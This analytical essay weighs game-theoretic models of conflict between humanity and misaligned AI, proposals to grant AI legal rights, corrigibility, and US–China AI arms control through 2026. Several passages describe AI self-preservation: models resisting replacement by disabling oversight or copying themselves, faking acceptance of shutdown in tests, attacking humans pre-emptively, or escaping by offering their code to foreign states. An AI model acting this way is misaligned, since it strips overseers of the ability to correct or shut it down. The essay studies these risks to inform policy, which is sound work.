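| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000. Threatening to punish the AI would not help because it already expects people to destroy it.

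The result depends on how much an attacker hopes to gain. If a one-sided attack were worth 2,500 instead of 5,000, each side would prefer peace as long as it expected peace from the other, and the game would become a trust dilemma. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games are possible, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

One apparent solution is to give AI systems a right not to be deleted while still letting companies make them work. In one version, the AI gets a payoff of 1,500 if it obeys, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and its owners keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack by humans were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the arrangement would fail, because giving the AI more than 1,000 would leave its owners with less than 3,000. The AI would also have reason to doubt that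 the right would last, since people would gain by taking it away.

### Could trade keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Companies already have these rights. Courts could enforce small deals, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. A contract in which people and an AI promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it.

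In their model, each deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a one-sided attack. Trade can therefore discourage attack in a way that a right against deletion alone cannot, because both sides gain from it and neither has to make a sacrifice that it will later want to undo.

The model gives distant gains the same weight as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that giving distant gains less weight would generally only increase the number of deals needed, but it could also remove the incentive for peace. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance after each deal that trading will end, perhaps because a new government repeals the AI's rights. The expected value of all the deals is then 3/0.001 = 3,000, which is less than 5,000 however patient the two sides are. With these payoffs, the chance must be below 0.06% for the deals to be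 worth more than 5,000.

Trade must also have no known end if it is to discourage attack. If both sides knew which deal would be the last, neither would have future trade to lose after it, so each would have reason to attack then, or slightly earlier to strike first. AI companies routinely retire old models, and an announced retirement date could create this problem.

Even when trade is worth more than an attack, peace is not certain. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their solution turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which mutual attack is still stable. If peaceful trade is worth *V* to each side, a side should keep the peace when it thinks the other will do so with a probability above 1,000/(*V* − 4,000).

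| Value of peaceful trade to each side (*V*) | Confidence needed to keep the peace |
|---|---|
| 5,500 | 67% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |

Legal rights could increase that confidence by showing the AI that people understand the value of trade and intend to continue it.

There is some evidence that trade discourages violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite a 1999 review in which about twice as many studies linked trade to peace as found the opposite. They also cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. But trade does not guarantee peace, since Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914. And none of this evidence concerns a trading partner that might soon not need human labour.

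### Would a much stronger AI keep its side of the bargain?

Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI would have no reason to stay at peace with humanity if it could defeat humanity with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from trade. They think only an extremely powerful AI would reach that point, because people can be useful even to a system that is better than they are at everything.

For example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour might be able to do her own taxes in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge $300. Hiring the accountant would still save the lawyer $200, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible might pay people to maintain its computers so that it could use all its computing power for mathematics.

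The example shows that trade can be profitable, but not that it is better than theft. If the lawyer could take the accountant's house without any risk, saving $200 on her taxes would give her little reason not to. An AI would compare the value of human work with the value of everything people own and use. Salib and Goldstein partly concede this point, acknowledging that if the AI were short of energy, which people also need, it might do better to take the power stations and let people starve.

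In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi gives a different reason for a powerful AI to respect human property. Assadi thinks property is secure because people coordinate on a convention, regardless of who is strongest. If many AI systems relied on the same convention to deal with each other, an AI that robbed people might alarm the others. This may be the best hope for a bargain with much stronger systems, but such conventions can exclude the weak. Salib and Goldstein themselves describe how the Portuguese Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism, while other people's property in Portugal was much safer.

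Rights might also help an AI become that strong. It could use its earnings to buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. If AI systems owned property, the threat of losing it could deter them from breaking the rules.

They also argue that an AI capable of threatening humanity would probably attack anyway if it had no rights, so granting rights would at worst delay the war. That reply depends heavily on their original table. If people and AI are really in a trust dilemma, peace may be possible without property rights, and granting them could turn a manageable system into a dangerous rival. A delay could also be harmful, because people might have a chance against the AI today but none after it has spent ten years growing richer.

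### Would an AI mind being shut down?

All these arguments depend on an AI having goals that a shutdown would frustrate. Current systems may not have stable goals of this kind. An agent that works on a task for an hour might have the goal of finishing it but no goal about whether a different model replaces it next month.

There are some signs that this could change. Salib and Goldstein cite studies in which models that learned of plans to replace them sometimes tried to disable their oversight or copy themselves elsewhere. These studies show that current models can find reasons to resist replacement, but not that they have lasting goals. Salib and Goldstein consider today's models too weak for a real conflict with humanity, but expect later ones to be more dangerous because companies are deliberately building systems that can pursue long-term goals.

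A more basic objection is that a well-designed AI should accept being shut down. Researchers call such a system corrigible. It would have no reason to attack first, even if it were sure that people were about to switch it off. Corrigibility would therefore remove the AI's half of the security dilemma, even if people could not confirm that the system was corrigible. If they panicked and shut down a harmless system, they would lose a valuable product but would not start a war.

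It is hard to make an AI system that accepts being shut down. Most goals give a system some reason to keep running, and a model may accept shutdown in a test because it predicts that it will pass and be left running. Salib and Goldstein say that banning dangerous AI until researchers can make it safe might be wise, if feasible, but their proposal is for a world in which companies build misaligned systems anyway.

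Giving AI systems legal rights is hard to combine with making them corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction and shutdown. An AI that can sue people for destroying it has legal grounds to resist being shut down. Granting such rights too early could therefore weaken one of the best protections people have. But if an AI is already resisting when people offer it rights, it might see the offer as a trick.

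### When a rival state is watching

Goldstein treats humanity as a single player in both analyses, but a government that wants to shut down an AI system also has to think about its rivals. A six-month shutdown could use up most or all of the American lead over China, so the US government might keep running a system it distrusted, especially if the warning signs were ambiguous.

That hesitation could make an immediate attack by the AI less likely, because a system that expects rivalry to protect it has less reason to hurry. But the hesitation would also give the system more time to grow stronger, so a later attempt to shut it down would be more dangerous. Officials who foresaw this might decide to act at once, before the evidence was clear.

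An AI could also exploit rivalry between states. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that a superintelligence might send its code and engineering instructions to foreign governments with little to lose, promising to help them dominate the world. A government that feared its neighbours more than the AI might accept. An AI facing shutdown at home might even survive by being stolen by a foreign power.

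Salib and Goldstein cite work by Michael Vermeer of RAND suggesting that stopping a rogue AI might require shutting down the internet worldwide. The United States and China would then have to switch off their networks together, each trusting that the other was not using the emergency to gain an advantage.

Humans might not even agree on who had attacked them. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe four runs of another of RAND's Day After AGI exercises. Players acted as the president's senior national security advisers and had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The simulated attack crippled American infrastructure and killed dozens of people, according to the newsletter *FP! Week In Review, Briefly #12* (2025). The suspects included China, terrorists and a rogue AI, and each would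 have called for a very different response.

If Washington blamed China for an attack by a rogue AI, it might retaliate against a government whose help it needed. If it blamed a rogue AI for a Chinese attack, it might ask China for help and reveal its weaknesses to the attacker. A state could also attack deliberately and claim that its AI had escaped, which would make a real escape harder to believe. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI could admit that the agents were its own without causing an international crisis. If a Chinese company's agents had done the same, Beijing would have had to convince Washington that nobody had ordered the attack.

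## When can cooperation survive mutual fear?

A frightened government may not believe its rival even when the rival is telling the truth, whether about an escaped AI or about its own plans. Fear can defeat an agreement in several ways:

- Each side hides its work, so neither can tell whether the other is holding back.
- Each refuses inspections, because inspectors might steal its methods or pick out targets.
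- Each treats the other's offers as tricks to slow it down.
- Each thinks the first to cheat would win everything, so even a small chance of cheating looks intolerable.

The United States and the Soviet Union ran into all of these problems in 1946, when they discussed putting nuclear technology under international control.

### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 the American government published a plan from a committee under Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State. A panel led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, had drafted it with much help from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The panel thought inspectors alone could not police national nuclear industries, because much of the work is the same for a power station as for a bomb, and inspectors would have to guess what each country intended.

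The Acheson-Lilienthal plan avoided this problem by having an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any country that opened its own mine or enrichment plant would break the rules, whatever it said the facility was for. The authority would also spread its plants around the world. A country that seized the plants on its territory would gain little advantage over the others, which would have perhaps a year to respond before it had a bomb.

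President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch made it tougher. His version of 14 June promised swift punishment for violators and barred the permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to block it. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months.

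| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **What comes first** | The Soviet Union opens its territory and gives up control of its mines and plants | The United States destroys its bombs |
| **What comes last** | The United States gives up its bombs | The two sides settle how to check for cheating |
| **The danger if the process stops halfway** | Only the United States has bombs, and it knows where Soviet industry is | The Soviet Union may be building a bomb in secret, and the United States has none |

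Each proposal asked the other side to take the first big risk. Soviet leaders also had reason to fear that a survey of their mines and factories would show American bombers where to aim. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none at the end of December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could still block the plan with its veto in the Security Council.

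A better order of steps might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, before the plan existed, and Baruch would not compromise on the veto. Rivals can often make disarmament less frightening by dividing it into small steps, so that neither risks much at a time. This was hard to do in 1946 because an America that had scrapped half its bombs would still have been the only country with any, so nearly all the risk lay in the last step. An agreement on superintelligence could have the same difficulty if one hidden project were enough to win.

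### A treaty that held for a time

New START, a treaty the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Relations were bad for most of the time the treaty was in force, especially after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, but both countries met the limits by the deadline in February 2018.

Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, and together they made 328. They also sent each other more than 25,000 notices about the movement and condition of their weapons. Inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads, but the host kept the warheads covered so that inspectors couldn't see their design.

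Good inspections were only part of the reason New START worked. Suppose Russia had secretly deployed 100 extra warheads, about 6% more than the treaty allowed. American submarines could still have destroyed Russia in retaliation, so Russia would have gained very little. The United States could also have taken its time to respond. Neither country had to disarm first, because both had seven years to make their reductions.

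Inspections under New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and it expired in February 2026. Its collapse was a serious loss, but neither side had to rush to attack, because both could still retaliate. A government that discovered its rival had cheated on a superintelligence treaty might not have that protection. Such a treaty would be easier to keep if nuclear weapons or strong defences still protected the side that had fallen behind.

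### Which gestures are convincing?

A government may want evidence that its rival is peaceful before it accepts any of these risks. The political scientist Andrew Kydd explains in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) how a state can provide this evidence through costly signals, which are gestures that a trustworthy state would be willing to make but an aggressor would not.

Suppose that reassuring a rival is worth 5 to a peaceful state, because it ends a race the state never wanted, and 8 to an aggressor, which hopes to catch the rival off guard. The figures below are invented to show how the theory might apply to AI.

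| Gesture | Cost to a peaceful state | Cost to an aggressor | Who would make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising never to use AI to dominate others | 0 | 0 | Both |
| Publishing some research on AI safety | 1 | 1 | Both |
| Letting foreign inspectors confirm that its largest data centres are not training a model above an agreed size | 3 | 10 | Only the peaceful state |
| Closing all its leading AI companies | 9 | 15 | Neither |

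The inspections would make a peaceful state lose some secrets and some time, but an aggressor would lose the project it was relying on to dominate everyone else. Accepting them is convincing because of this difference, and a large sacrifice is not enough without it. If a gesture meant a loss of 6 for both kinds of state, only the aggressor would make it, because reassuring the rival is worth more to the aggressor.

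Kydd uses the theory to explain the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the army would shrink by 500,000 soldiers and that several tank divisions would leave Eastern Europe. The next year he let the region's Communist governments fall. A Soviet leader who planned to invade Western Europe would have needed the tanks and the allies. Gorbachev's earlier pause in nuclear testing had impressed the US government much less, partly because a country that has just finished a series of tests gives up little by pausing.

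Costly signals are harder to send with AI than with tanks. Other states could see Soviet tanks leave Hungary, and sending them back would have taken time. With AI, an aggressor might open its largest data centres to inspectors while training its best model somewhere else, and so lose perhaps 3 from the gesture instead of 10. It would then be willing to make the same gesture as a peaceful state, and other states could not use the gesture to tell the two apart.

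### What could inspectors check?

A superintelligence project in late 2026 would probably need a very large number of chips in one or a few places. A data centre with 100,000 chips of the kind used to train recent models draws roughly 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. The building, power lines and heat are hard to hide from satellites, and much harder to hide than ideas or files.

| What to check | How outsiders could check it | What they might miss |
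|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Follow sales from the few companies that make them, then count the chips on site | Smuggled chips and secret factories |
| Electricity and cooling | Satellite pictures and power records | What the computers are doing |
| Large training runs | Inspectors, or devices on the chips that record when thousands of them work on one job | Smaller runs, and runs split among many sites |
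| Better algorithms | Interviews and whistleblowers | Most of them |
| Copies of a finished model | Almost nothing | A file on a few storage drives |

Inspections can also reveal too much. *The Manhattan Trap* draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this is why arms control is rare even though arms races are expensive. An inspection has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state. If no inspection can do both, the state may prefer an expensive arms race. The covers placed over warheads during New START inspections solved this problem for one kind of weapon.

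Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later found that two features of a technology make the problem worse. One is that its military and civilian uses look alike, so inspectors have to look closely. The other is that it is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so a close inspection reveals many other secrets. AI in general has both features, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty covering all of it would probably fail.

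They think a treaty on superintelligence is much more promising because the project would stand out. It would need the largest data centres, which few civilian users need, and nothing in the economy would depend on a system that did not exist yet. Satellites could detect the construction without revealing anything that rivals did not already know. States could protect their military secrets by keeping the computers that train the largest models away from those that run AI for the armed forces. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could detect some of what satellites missed.

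This argument has become weaker as AI companies have grown. Their most advanced models are also their products, and they use similar chips to train models, serve customers and do research. If AI takes over the research on its own successors, companies could develop superintelligence in data centres that appear to be doing ordinary business. Inspectors would then need to know what the computers were doing, which is information that companies and governments want to protect.

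Better algorithms could also make a project small enough to escape notice. Katzke and Futerman admit in a footnote that this would make control harder, as would training one model across many distant sites. Suppose a treaty bans training runs that use more than 100,000 chips, and a dangerous model needs 300,000 when the treaty is signed. If better algorithms cut that number to a third each year, the treaty would permit training the model after one year.

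| Years after signing | Chips needed | Electricity needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 420 megawatts |
| 1 | 100,000 | 140 megawatts |
| 2 | 33,000 | 47 megawatts |
| 3 | 11,000 | 16 megawatts |

After one year, a state could build the dangerous model without breaking the limit. To prevent this, the limit would have to fall by two-thirds every year, and it would soon cover many harmless businesses. This objection is most serious for a fixed limit meant to last a long time. A treaty meant to provide two years for safety research could start with a lower limit and expire before the checks stopped working.

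Nobody knows where to set the limit. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) list how much computing it takes to reach important levels of capability among the main unanswered questions. They also point out that models can now solve harder problems by using more computing to think before they answer. A model that looked safe when inspectors measured the computing used to train it could therefore become more capable later, if its owner ran it on more chips.

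Katzke and Futerman reply that imperfect checks can work in a trust dilemma, because they only have to make each side confident enough that the other is complying. Suppose a state thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival is complying, and that an inspection would catch a cheat 70% of the time and never accuse an honest state. One clean inspection raises its confidence to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3), or 83%. A second raises it to 94%.

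The confidence a state needs in its rival's cooperation depends on what it would lose if it were wrong. In Katzke and Futerman's example, slightly more than 11% is enough. A state that saw a rival's secret race as a catastrophe might need to be 92% sure, as in the harsher version of the game, so it would want both inspections. The second would help only if it could catch something the first had missed. If the rival was cheating at a site inspectors did not know about, visits to the known sites would not reveal it, however many there were.

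### Proposals that do not rest on threats

Some strategists want states to make a race less dangerous without the threats of sabotage that MAIM calls for. Under one such plan, which Mazarr calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and avoid using new AI abilities to bully other countries. Each would watch the other's progress closely, invest enough not to fall far behind, and protect its society against attacks and accidents involving AI.

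Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for promises to solve the problem, and relies mainly on resilience. If power grids, hospitals and data centres could survive an attack, each side would have less to fear from the other's progress. Mazarr also assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. If one side suddenly pulled far ahead, the other might conclude that its defences were about to fail, and the promise not to attack would be hardest to keep.

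The AGI Rideout strategy of Frelinger and Mueller goes further, because the United States could follow it whatever China did. It draws on the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and it aims to leave future leaders as many choices as possible in a world with advanced AI. Another RAND analyst, Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, likewise argues for making resilience and risk management central to AI competition. These ideas avoid the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan, since no country has to go first. But a resilient country can still build an AI that it cannot control, and the spare data centres that protected the AI from an enemy could even give it more places to run if it escaped.

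Pacing AI research is one response to that danger. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to help develop tools to pace automated AI research. IFP, a Washington think tank, found the request too vague and proposed a more precise version. Experts would identify which kinds of automated research were likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have reason to move computers and staff from that research into safety work or into spreading existing AI. Progress could still be much faster than it is today.

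Governments can agree on this approach even if they disagree about the future. An official who thinks AI will never cross the threshold loses little by accepting it. IFP also says that such policies should not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. One country would find that difficult to arrange alone, and several of IFP's 23 recommendations prepare for an international agreement. IFP wants government and industry to build a data centre that outsiders can fully verify, and it wants American officials to use their talks with China to write shared guidelines and prepare ways to check compliance. It also wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead. Chinese officials could take those controls as proof that the talks were a trick.

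| Proposal | What the rival has to accept | Danger it mainly reduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilient Equilibrium | A promise not to attack AI projects | War between states | The promise may not survive a sudden jump in AI |
| AGI Rideout | Nothing | War and coercion | It does not slow AI or make it safer |
| Pacing | Shared limits on the riskiest research, if one country is not to fall behind | Loss of control | It needs thresholds and checks that do not exist yet |

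A government could combine parts of all three, but some parts conflict. Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing AI facilities so that a single attack can't destroy them all, but inspectors need a small number of large, known sites. A country that wanted both safety from attack and a believable agreement would have to harden its data centres openly and tell its rival where they were.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

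Officials from the Biden administration and China met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate change. The Americans were more interested in managing the technology's risks.

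*Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators were soon saying that Washington wanted to talk because it was afraid of losing the race, and that they expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway. Some American supporters of the talks gave them further cause for suspicion. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former officials who valued the talks for what they could reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. This is a good argument to use in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to disclose as little as possible.

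Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first round took place in September, as part of trade negotiations. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai explains that the trade negotiators already met often and had a fairly stable channel. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the Americans kept controls on chip exports out of the proposal. This made agreement easier, but those controls are the American policy that China most resents.

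Later that week in Washington, Trump and Xi accepted the alert channel and regular talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in one term. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council of an "AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind, and the White House said that both leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The difference does no harm in a press release, but to write a treaty the two sides would have to agree on whether they were limiting chatbots or systems that could overpower them both.

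An early alert could keep an AI's escape from being mistaken for an act of war. But a state could send the same alert after a deliberate attack, so the alert would need supporting evidence. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, as of 17 November, the US and Chinese governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

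Bessent described more ambitious plans in a speech on 10 November. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. The paper also reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he feared losing the American lead.

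When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump spoke against global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi called for the two countries to work together on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they agreed on some basic protections. The clearest result was an agreement that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, which Bessent described the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement goes further than a 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it would be very hard to check, because an inspector examining a missile or a drone could not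 tell whether a person or a machine would decide to fire it.

The United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved. By Kydd's standard, neither government has yet done much to prove its intentions, because an aggressor would also be happy to hold talks, install a hotline and promise to keep people in charge. Neither country has announced a limit on AI training or invited the other to inspect a data centre.

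Small steps may still be the right way to begin. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, argues that sweeping agreements are unrealistic for now and recommends building trust through practical cooperation, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their hotlines. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* warns that support from the two presidents will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless government agencies can test models, define thresholds and act on what they find. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described could begin to build those skills on both sides, and would reveal much less than an inspection. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi planned to meet again in 2026, at a summit in the United States.
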